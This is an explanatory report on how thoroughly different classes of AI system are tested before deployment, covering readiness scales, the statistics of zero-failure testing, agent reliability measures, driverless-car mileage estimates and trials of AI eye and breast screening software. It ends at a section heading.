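# How well tested are AI systems when they are put to use? Perception, generative, agentic and embodied AI compared

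## What are the four classes of AI system, and did they really arrive one after another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that normally takes human judgement, such as recognising a face, writing a letter or driving a car. The systems in use today fall into four broad classes, which are easiest to tell apart by their output. A *perception system* turns an image, a sound or a sensor signal into a label, a score or a location. A *generative system* produces text, images, audio or code on request. An *agent* is a generative model with tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. An *embodied system* controls a machine that moves in the physical world, such as a car or a robot.

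The kind of output a system produces also determines what its errors do. When a woman has a chest scan at a clinic, a perception system that marks suspicious spots on the image can miss a tumour. A generative system that drafts the letter with her results can include a false sentence about her lungs. An agent in the billing office that handles her complaint about paying twice can refund a stranger, and the driverless taxi that takes her home can turn the wrong way into a one-way street.

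From the scan to the taxi, the gap between a system's output and its consequences shrinks, and so does the room for *human oversight*, meaning a person's ability and duty to watch a system, correct it and stop it. The missed tumour and the false sentence are at first only errors on a screen. A radiologist can look at the scan again and a doctor can read the letter before it goes out, so harm comes only if somebody relies on the output. The refund leaves the account before anybody reads anything, though the clinic may get it back. With the taxi, there may be a second or two in which to act, and the result cannot be undone. Severity does not follow the same order, since a missed tumour can kill and a wrong refund is mostly an annoyance. The gap also depends on what a system is connected to. If a face recogniser is connected to a door lock, its label opens the door with nobody in between.

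From the outside, agents look like chatbots. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a control loop around a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. The loop plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, and decides when to stop. It also adds failures that a chatbot does not have: it may never end, it may take an action that nobody can reverse, and text returned by a tool may contain somebody else's instructions. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, raised a case very like the refund case. It asked its community which evaluations they would want to see first if they had to decide in 2026 whether to launch an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. Any good answer would include *containment*, meaning technical limits on what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Examples are a cap on the size of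 a refund and a payment system that can only send money back to the card it came from.

### A chip maker's sequence

People often describe the four classes as arriving one after another. The best-known version comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, whose chips do much of the computing behind modern AI. In March 2025 he opened the company's annual conference with a short history of AI. He said that perception AI (computer vision and speech recognition) came first, about a decade earlier, followed by generative AI, the main concern of the previous five years. Then came "agentic" AI, and the next wave would be physical AI, the kind that runs robots. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he told the audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us".

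The number of waves Huang lists changes from speech to speech. Two months earlier, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, he had gone straight from generative to physical AI, according to NVIDIA's write-up, which covers agents separately. Seipel (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*, reports that he said this in the same keynote in which he launched a new family of graphics chips. By March 2026 he had made reasoning a separate step. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he goes from ChatGPT to o1, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and then to Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. He then estimated that demand for computing had grown a millionfold in two years, and said he could see at least a trillion dollars of demand for his chips through 2027.

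Huang's account is still fairly accurate as a history of demand. He sells chips, and he describes the order in which different uses of AI became reasons to buy them. But such a history can leave out decades in which a technology already worked to some degree on hardware made by others.

### The longer record

A dated timeline looks less orderly. The choice of milestone in each row is debatable, but moving one by a few years would not change the overall pattern.

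| Class | Research breakthrough | Early product | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 2012: a neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 1998: the US regulator approves software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms | Mid-2010s, in phones and voice assistants |
| Generative | 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2020: OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 | 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 |
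| Agents | 2022: researchers get language models to alternate between reasoning and calling tools | 2023: ChatGPT plug-ins; 2025: Claude Code | 2025–2026, among programmers first |
| Embodied | 2005: five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert race | 1961: General Motors installs the first industrial robot arm | Factory arms by the 1980s; driverless taxis, in a limited number of cities, in the 2020s |

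The early product is 14 years older than the breakthrough beside it for perception systems, and 44 years older for embodied systems. The 1961 arm only repeated stored movements and had no AI in it, so a defender of the four waves could fairly object to counting it. But a small neural network steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and in 1995 researchers from the same university crossed the United States in a car that did nearly all of its own steering while they worked the pedals. In the year of ChatGPT's release, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) were already grading the readiness of self-driving cars, cleaning robots, warehouse robots, face recognition and machine translation in *AI Watch*, a study for the European Commission.

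So the fourth wave has to mean only general-purpose robots that run on large models like those behind chatbots, rather than all embodied AI. Huang predicted in January 2025 that a ChatGPT moment for these robots was "just around the corner".

The picture of waves does more harm when people assume that the classes that arrived earlier are more mature. A clinic still needs to ask how often its AI scan reader misses tumours, even though NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* credits early neural networks with having "solved perception". The order also fails for embodied AI, the last class in the sequence. Driverless cars went through decades of road trials before the public could ride in one with nobody at the wheel, while ChatGPT went from release to mass use in months.

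The classes also build on one another. An agent contains a generative model by definition, and an agent that works from screenshots or photographed receipts has to recognise what is on them. A driverless taxi depends on perception to recognise pedestrians and road signs, though it can drive without a chatbot. When a system of one class contains another, it also inherits the other's faults. If the billing agent misreads a 1 as a 7 on the patient's receipt, that perception error leads to a wrong refund. Similarly, the taxi's wrong turn may have begun with a missed no-entry sign.

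Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, turn this into a rule that a system is only as ready as its least ready part. That rule is too generous for error rates, because a chain of parts can be right less often than any single part. If two parts in a chain are each right 99 times in 100, their errors are independent and neither corrects the other, then both are right only about 98 times in 100.

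### Readiness levels

The rule about the least ready part belongs to a tradition that began with spacecraft. NASA introduced a scale of seven technology readiness levels in the 1980s, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to the National Academies Press' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. At level 1, a basic principle has been observed and reported. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype works in the real operating environment. A level 8 system is complete and "flight qualified", and a level 9 system has flown. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* also lists exit criteria, the documents an engineer must produce to leave each level. For levels 3 to 8, these are test or analytical results that confirm earlier predictions. Only level 9 requires documented results from an actual mission.

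Machine learning fits badly with that reliance on prediction. An engineer can calculate what load a strut should bear and then test it, but nobody can work out from a neural network's design how often it will misread scans at a new hospital. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which reviews readiness scales and proposes a new one, gives the usual reasons. AI systems depend on their data, behave partly at random and suffer from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those that arise in use. A system that passed in the laboratory may therefore perform worse in the field, in ways that are hard to foresee.

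Lavin and colleagues rebuilt the scale for machine learning, with levels from 0 to 9. Public benchmark data are good enough for level 2. Level 4 requires real data from the intended use, and measures that matter to the eventual user. At level 8 the team runs the finished system in "shadow mode", where it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring for changes in the data. Their example of a card documenting a system's level is for a program that reads slides of brain tissue. According to the card, the program is only at level 4, despite an accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main types of brain cancer, because it was built on the assumption that every image comes from the same sensor as its training images, a change of imaging source means retraining the whole model, and a human expert must stay involved.

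A system can also move down the scale. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier, where the team must integrate and test it again. This is common sense for a spacecraft but awkward for a product that rents its language model from another company, because the supplier may change the model without telling anyone. A billing agent that reached its level in March may be running on a different model in April. Naik and colleagues list such silent changes among the failures specific to agents.

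Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also plotted readiness against generality, the breadth of what a technology has to do, and found the highest readiness levels only among narrow technologies. Some of their 2022 grades must be out of date, because general chatbots have since come into very wide use. But the maturity of generative AI can still be judged only for a named use, because drafting appointment reminders and explaining a tumour to a patient are different uses of the same model. *Maturity* here means how far evidence from a stated use has shown that a system is fit for that use. *Reliability* means how consistently the system does what it should under the conditions in which people use it. A system may be reliable but not mature if nobody has yet collected the evidence, and a popular system may be neither reliable nor mature.

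Popularity is not evidence that an AI system works reliably. Under the scale that Vasquez and colleagues propose, a product on the market with no monitoring stays at level 8, qualified but not proven. They also cite national-security interviews and case studies by Browne and colleagues, in which commercially mature systems at level 9 on NASA's scale fell as low as level 1 on a scale that included AI-specific risks. There is some reason to doubt these scales too. Vasquez and colleagues tried theirs on graduate theses, which is far from showing that products at higher levels fail less often.

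The ladders for agents are newer still. MLCommons (2026) has drafted one whose lowest rung means only that a system may be capable of the task. The second rung means that it can do the task, and the third that it will stay within its boundaries. MLCommons argues that the ladder is needed because current agent benchmarks were never meant to inform decisions about deployment. It has a benchmark to promote, but Naik and colleagues found something similar. Among 103 agent benchmarks in their collection, a keyword search flagged only 11 as touching on consequential actions, such as refunds. They also assessed 30 public agent programs on a scale from 0 to 7, using only code and documentation. Eighteen received a grade, and 17 of those got a 1. The rules cap any program at 2 until somebody produces evidence from actual runs, so the low grades mostly reflect missing evidence rather than poor performance.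 Naik and colleagues, who work mainly at an AI company, have not yet validated the scale.

### Four kinds of evidence

The numbered levels of these ladders rest on a few kinds of evidence, which apply to all four classes. The easiest to collect is a *benchmark score*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the scan reader, it might be an archive of several thousand images with known diagnoses. Anyone can repeat the test and compare systems on it. But the score covers only the cases in the archive, so it may not hold in a clinic with a different scanner and different patients.

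A *controlled trial in conditions of use* tests the system in the clinic. Some patients get a radiologist with the software and others a radiologist without it, ideally assigned at random, and the researchers compare the patients' outcomes. This is the best way to find out whether the software helps those radiologists with those patients. But it is slow, and the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the results come in.

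*Records of supervised use* come from systems that already do the work while a person stands ready to step in, such as a clerk who approves each refund or a safety driver behind the wheel. The records can be enormous, and they come from real conditions. But they count only interventions, so a wrong refund that the clerk approved looks the same in the log as a correct one. The figures therefore measure the clerk and the AI agent together, and they may change if the clerk is removed.

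*Outcome data from unsupervised use* are counts of what happened when nobody was checking each output, such as crashes per million miles or refunds that the clinic later had to reverse. They come closest to the mission results that NASA requires at level 9, but they can be collected only after the public has been exposed to the risk. They also apply only to the *operating domain*, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system had permission to run, so a million miles in dry Phoenix is weak evidence of how a car would perform in snow.

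Each kind of evidence is not always stronger than the one before, because a trial comes with a comparison group and a record of operations often does not. A taxi company's crash count means little without a comparison to the crashes of human drivers on the same streets.

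## How much testing does it take to show that a system rarely fails?

Suppose the clinic's billing agent handles 100 test refunds and gets every one right. It may still make mistakes, because an agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong would pass the same test more often than not. The failure rate the clinic can rule out depends on the number of tests, and takes only a few lines of algebra to work out.

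### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's chance of failing on any one refund. If the refunds are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n refunds without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The clinic does not know p, but it can reject any value so large that a clean run would have been a fluke. By convention, a fluke is something with a chance below 5 per cent. The largest value of p that survives is the solution of

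(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. They state it for series of more than 30 patients.

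| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.03 |

The clinic needs ten times as many tests without a failure to claim a failure rate ten times lower. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 100 clean refunds, 3 per cent is the highest failure rate that is still plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. If the clerk who does the job now gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong, a clinic that mistook this upper bound for an estimate would turn down an agent that may well be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this kind of caution and recommends starting from a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The result then depends on the prior. Two standard priors meant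 to express ignorance give average estimates of about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent after the same 100 refunds. The paper recommends putting real knowledge into the prior, but there may be little of it about a new AI system.

### From refunds to road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies the same algebra to driverless cars, with each mile as one trial. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, a developer needs about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the equivalent figures are lower,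 at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

Most cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the 275-million-mile test. A car 20 per cent safer than a human driver would still be involved in an average of 2.4 deaths over that distance, and would have about a one-in-eleven chance of completing it with none. To have a three-in-four chance of passing, a car would have to be about ten times as safe as a human driver.

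Once there has been a death, the developer has to compare death rates, which takes much more driving. Suppose again that the car is 20 per cent safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Counts of rare events vary by chance by roughly their square root, which here is between 6 and 7, so a gap of 11 is only just wide enough to rule out luck at 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the developer would miss the improvement half the time, because the car's count is about as likely to be above its average as below it. To cut the chance of missing it to 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive just over 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years. If the car were only 5 per cent safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. These distances are on the low side because they treat the human fatality rate as known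 and fixed, when it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

The estimates run to centuries partly because the fleet is small. Merely measuring a fatality rate like the human one to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, questions why the fleet should be so small, since 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. But no developer has 100,000 cars on the road before release, so most of the miles would have to come from carrying the public, as Waymo's driverless miles have.

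### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. The target they quote most often for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, although Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target leaves out software faults. They also show that the target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

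In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for rates of this kind. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

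An AI agent is much cheaper to copy than a flight computer and may also have far fewer decisions to make. Butler and Finelli found that having fewer decisions to test can greatly shorten testing. Their figure of a million years assumes ten inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same target takes 1.32 years. A billing agent is closer to this slow system. But someone has to check whether each test refund was correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers can make testing slower than real use.

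Testers can also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but the gains shrink over time. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054, so nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. When Butler and Finelli projected such a trend for one experimental program, they estimated that the last fault that needed removing would take about 340,000 years to appear.

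Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for showing that complex software was this reliable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Many uses of AI have far looser targets. If the clinic can accept one wrong refund in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 tests with no wrong refunds.

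### Long tasks and repeated attempts

The same algebra applies to a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single bad step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9 per cent of steps right.

If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they do any damage, its chance of completing the 100 steps rises to 61 per cent. The calculation also underestimates the chance of success when errors cluster. Ten wrong entries caused by one misread receipt spoil only one task, whereas ten separate errors might spoil ten.

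Testers also run an agent several times on the same task, and there are two common ways to report the results. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

Testers average these figures over all the tasks. The pass@k figure suits a programmer who can run five versions of a program through automatic checks and keep one that works. It would overstate the billing agent's reliability, because the clinic cannot send five refunds and keep the best. The clinic needs the agent to get it right every time, so pass^k is the better measure.

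The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Here are two that both succeed 90 per cent of the time:

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: succeeds nine times in ten on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Predictable: always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average cannot tell these two agents apart. It measures consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the chance of success on a task. This gives 0.64 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one. An agent that failed every task every time would also get a 1, so the measure is only useful next to a success rate. The paper also found that the reliability of agents had improved less than their accuracy.

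The predictable agent is usually the better choice for the clinic. If it always gets refunds split between two cards wrong, for example, a clerk can take over all of those, but the erratic agent has no such group of refunds to hand over. Somebody has to discover the pattern first, though, and a test with no split refunds would make the predictable agent look perfect.

When a developer publishes only an average, raising it to the fifth power gives the lowest possible pass^5, provided the agent's attempts are independent. For both agents, which average 90 per cent, that minimum is 59 per cent. The actual pass^5 is that low only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

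### Where the sums go wrong

These calculations all assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases that will come up in use. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Suppose the billing agent passes 10,000 tests, but 5 per cent of real requests are of a type the tests left out. The bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the other 95 per cent. If the agent fails on every request of the untested type, its failure rate in use will be at least 5 per cent.

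A clean record also means little unless somebody looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question applies to the refunds too. If the clinic counts only complaints as failures, it will record an overpayment as a success whenever the patient keeps the money and says nothing.

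Independence is harder to check. Suppose a second AI system reviews each refund, and the agent and the reviewer each make a mistake on one refund in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one refund in 10,000. If they are copies of one model and make mistakes on the same receipts, both may be wrong on nearly one in 100, and the reviewer adds almost nothing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. Butler and Finelli had made the same objection to a popular method in aviation, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. The method's calculated failure rate is extremely low if the versions fail independently, but nobody could confirm independence by experiment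 at such low rates, and existing experiments gave reason to doubt it.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 cases between 2017 and 2019 in which test cars from four companies in California dropped out of self-driving mode. The monthly counts varied around the trend about twice as much as independent events would for Waymo, and about three times as much for Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2 per cent a month, but after correcting for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change.

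The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails, but not on how much harm each failure does. After 10,000 clean refunds, as many as 3 in 10,000 may still go wrong. If each mistake costs 50 dollars, the average loss is at most 1.5 cents a refund. If each one drains a million dollars from the clinic's account, the average loss could be as high as 300 dollars. Pan and colleagues describe agents' failures as mostly harmless with a few catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that did catastrophic harm 1 per cent of the time could still have an excellent average. A cap on the size of refunds helps more here than another 10,000 tests, because it limits the damage from failures that nobody has seen yet.

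Finally, an update can reset the count of failure-free operation to zero. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure. RAND's fleet would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles, and the developer would update the software many times in that period, so no single version would drive the whole distance. Developers can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but only if they know what the change did, which they often do not when the change is a retrained neural network.

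### Partial remedies

Kalra and Paddock list several methods that could supplement test driving, including simulation. A developer can run a billion simulated miles without endangering anybody, but the rule of three gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. To apply the result to real roads, the developer must assume that the simulator contains the situations that kill people, in roughly the right proportions, and that its pedestrians and sensors behave like real ones.

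Stress tests save time by concentrating on hard cases. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures happen sooner: giving the system more tasks, corrupting its inputs, and making its surroundings harsher, such as with bad weather or a broken tool. If pedestrians in heavy rain are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a tester can in principle divide the test's rate of rain-related failures by 1,000 to estimate the rate on the road. But the tester has to know how much more common the condition is in the test, and to have chosen the conditions in which the system fails. Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to doubt that anybody can do this for software. Mechanical parts tend to fail under too much of some identifiable stress, while software fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". Stress tests are therefore better at finding faults than at showing how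 few remain.

Near misses (such as an emergency stop, or a wrong refund that a clerk catches in time) and minor harms are much more common than disasters, so counting them takes less testing. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, which is why RAND's figure drops from 275 million miles to 3.9 million when injuries are counted instead of deaths. Predicting deaths from injuries or near misses requires assuming that the ratio is the same for the machine, which might not hold. For example, a car that never bumps the vehicle in front but cannot recognise a person lying in the road would have few minor crashes for each death. Calculating a rate of near misses also requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from published reports of AI incidents because the reports do not record this.

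A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI that also states which changes would make the evidence out of date. The combined argument is stronger than the separate pieces of evidence only if they do not share a flaw. If the simulator and the stress tests both leave out wheelchair users, a car that cannot recognise a wheelchair will pass both. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different kinds of evidence would raise the reliability that could be demonstrated, but not by enough to reach the strictest targets.

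Kalra and Paddock doubted that any combination of methods could establish before release how safe driverless cars are. They recommended pilot studies, with regulations that change as results come in. A pilot with 100 cars puts far fewer people at risk than a release of 100,000, but it takes 1,000 times as long to drive the same number of miles.

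## How reliable are systems that recognise images, faces and disease?

Perception systems are the easiest class to grade, because there is usually a right answer to check them against. A woman screened for breast cancer, for example, either has it or does not. But a single accuracy figure can mislead badly, so medical researchers use separate measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, or how likely a woman is to have cancer if her scan is flagged.

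Suppose the clinic screens 10,000 women without symptoms, and 80 of them have breast cancer. Its scan reader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent, close to what a large Swedish trial found for radiologists working with AI.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Cleared | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

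Only 64 of the 213 flagged women have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 30 per cent. Seven in ten of the worrying letters go to healthy women, even though the software clears almost every healthy woman it checks. There are so many of them that a small share still outnumbers the cancers. In general,

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

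where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. If the clinic used the same software on women who had found a lump, and one in five of them had cancer, the predictive value would be 93 per cent with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare. The scan reader classifies 98.4 per cent of these women correctly. A program that cleared everyone without examining the scans would miss every cancer and still be correct for 99.2 per cent of them.

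Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where somebody sets the threshold for calling a woman back. The software gives each scan a score, and the clinic calls the woman back if the score reaches that threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so a vendor's sensitivity figure is of little use to a clinic without the matching specificity.

### ImageNet and its retest

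The best-known benchmark for perception is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. It was used in an annual contest in which a model had five guesses at each picture. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got about 15 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for its nearest rival. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4 per cent, and the usual estimate for a human was about 5 per cent. Based on this comparison, people started writing that computers had overtaken human vision, although the human estimate came mainly from one researcher who had labelled 1,500 of the pictures himself.

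Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how well these results held up on new pictures. They collected 10,000 more photographs from the same website, uploaded in roughly the same years, and had the same kind of paid workers check the labels under the same instructions. Every model did worse. The best one fell from 83 to 72 per cent with one guess, and from 96 to 90 per cent with five. The five-guess drop was equal to about five years of progress, since the winner of the 2013 contest had scored 89 per cent on the old pictures.

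The drop is too large to be due to chance, which moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one percentage point. Overfitting, which many researchers would have guessed was the cause, does not fit the results well either. People had tuned their models against the same test pictures for years, so the models might have learned quirks of those pictures. The newest models had gone through the most tuning and should therefore have lost the most, but the best model lost less than 11 points, while the older AlexNet lost 12.5. The order of the models also hardly changed.

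Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the scores matched the old ones almost exactly. The difference in difficulty is a very mild form of distribution shift, but it lowered scores by 11 points even though the researchers did everything they could to avoid it.

A clinic will usually face bigger shifts than that, such as a new scanner. If the clinic starts to screen younger women, who get breast cancer less often, the predictive value will drop even if the software reads every scan as well as before. In the ImageNet retest, scores changed on the new pictures but the ranking mostly stayed the same, so a benchmark may help a buyer choose between two products even if it doesn't show how often either will be wrong.

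### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Screening relies on photographs of the retina, so it suits perception software. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the IDx-DR system to read these photographs without a doctor. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

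The decision rested partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices, where staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's results. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent.

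An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's better reference grading. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same photographs as the software, so neither could detect damage outside the frame. In the trial, the Wisconsin graders could see more than twice as much of the retina. The clinic staff also took worse pictures than professionals would have, and the trial took patients as they came, which made it less likely to favour easy cases.

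The trial was well designed, but its figures are less certain than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The trial formally tested only whether the sensitivity was above 75 per cent, although it is often remembered for beating a target of 85 per cent. Another 40 people had no complete grading from Wisconsin. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would be 80.7 per cent. The software could not use the photographs of a further 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial and appears among the authors' affiliations, though an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company.

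The disease was also more common in the trial than it would be at an ordinary practice, because partway through the organisers began to look for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. Of the people the software flagged, 73 per cent had the disease. At a practice where one patient in ten has it, the same sensitivity and specificity would lower that figure to about 51 per cent. This may be quite acceptable, since a false alarm means a trip to an eye specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same grading scale.

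Sensitivity also depends on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, describes a later test of IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. The software's sensitivity was 91 per cent when specialists graded the photographs on one standard scale, but 68 per cent when the same patients were graded on another. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, another review, reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system, but that figure measures sales rather than accuracy.

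### Google's system in Thailand

Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google began testing its retinopathy software there. The first large test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images already on file from the national screening programme. The test left out photographs that were too dark or blurred to read.

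In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed software that grades photographs of patients' eyes in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. In the first months of use, the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics could not darken a room properly, and slow internet connections delayed patients. Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the patient might then have to travel to a hospital for an examination that the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Nurses could often see that the eye looked healthy in the clear part of a rejected photograph.

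The study examined how people worked with the software and did not produce a new estimate of sensitivity. Beede and colleagues found that, before the software arrived, the nurses who made the first assessment of every photograph varied in how well they could do it. Google employed many of the researchers, which makes the findings that are awkward for the company more credible, but it also had a say in which clinics it worked with.

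*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of the software in live screening, covers 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for sight-threatening disease, but accuracy makes a screening test look better than it is, for the reason given above. The study had no comparison group, and a retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. The result is therefore good evidence that the software can grade photographs in a working clinic, but it does not show what would happen if the specialists stopped checking. Neither this study nor the IDx-DR trial shows that fewer patients went blind, because both measured agreement with expert graders.

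### A randomised trial of breast screening

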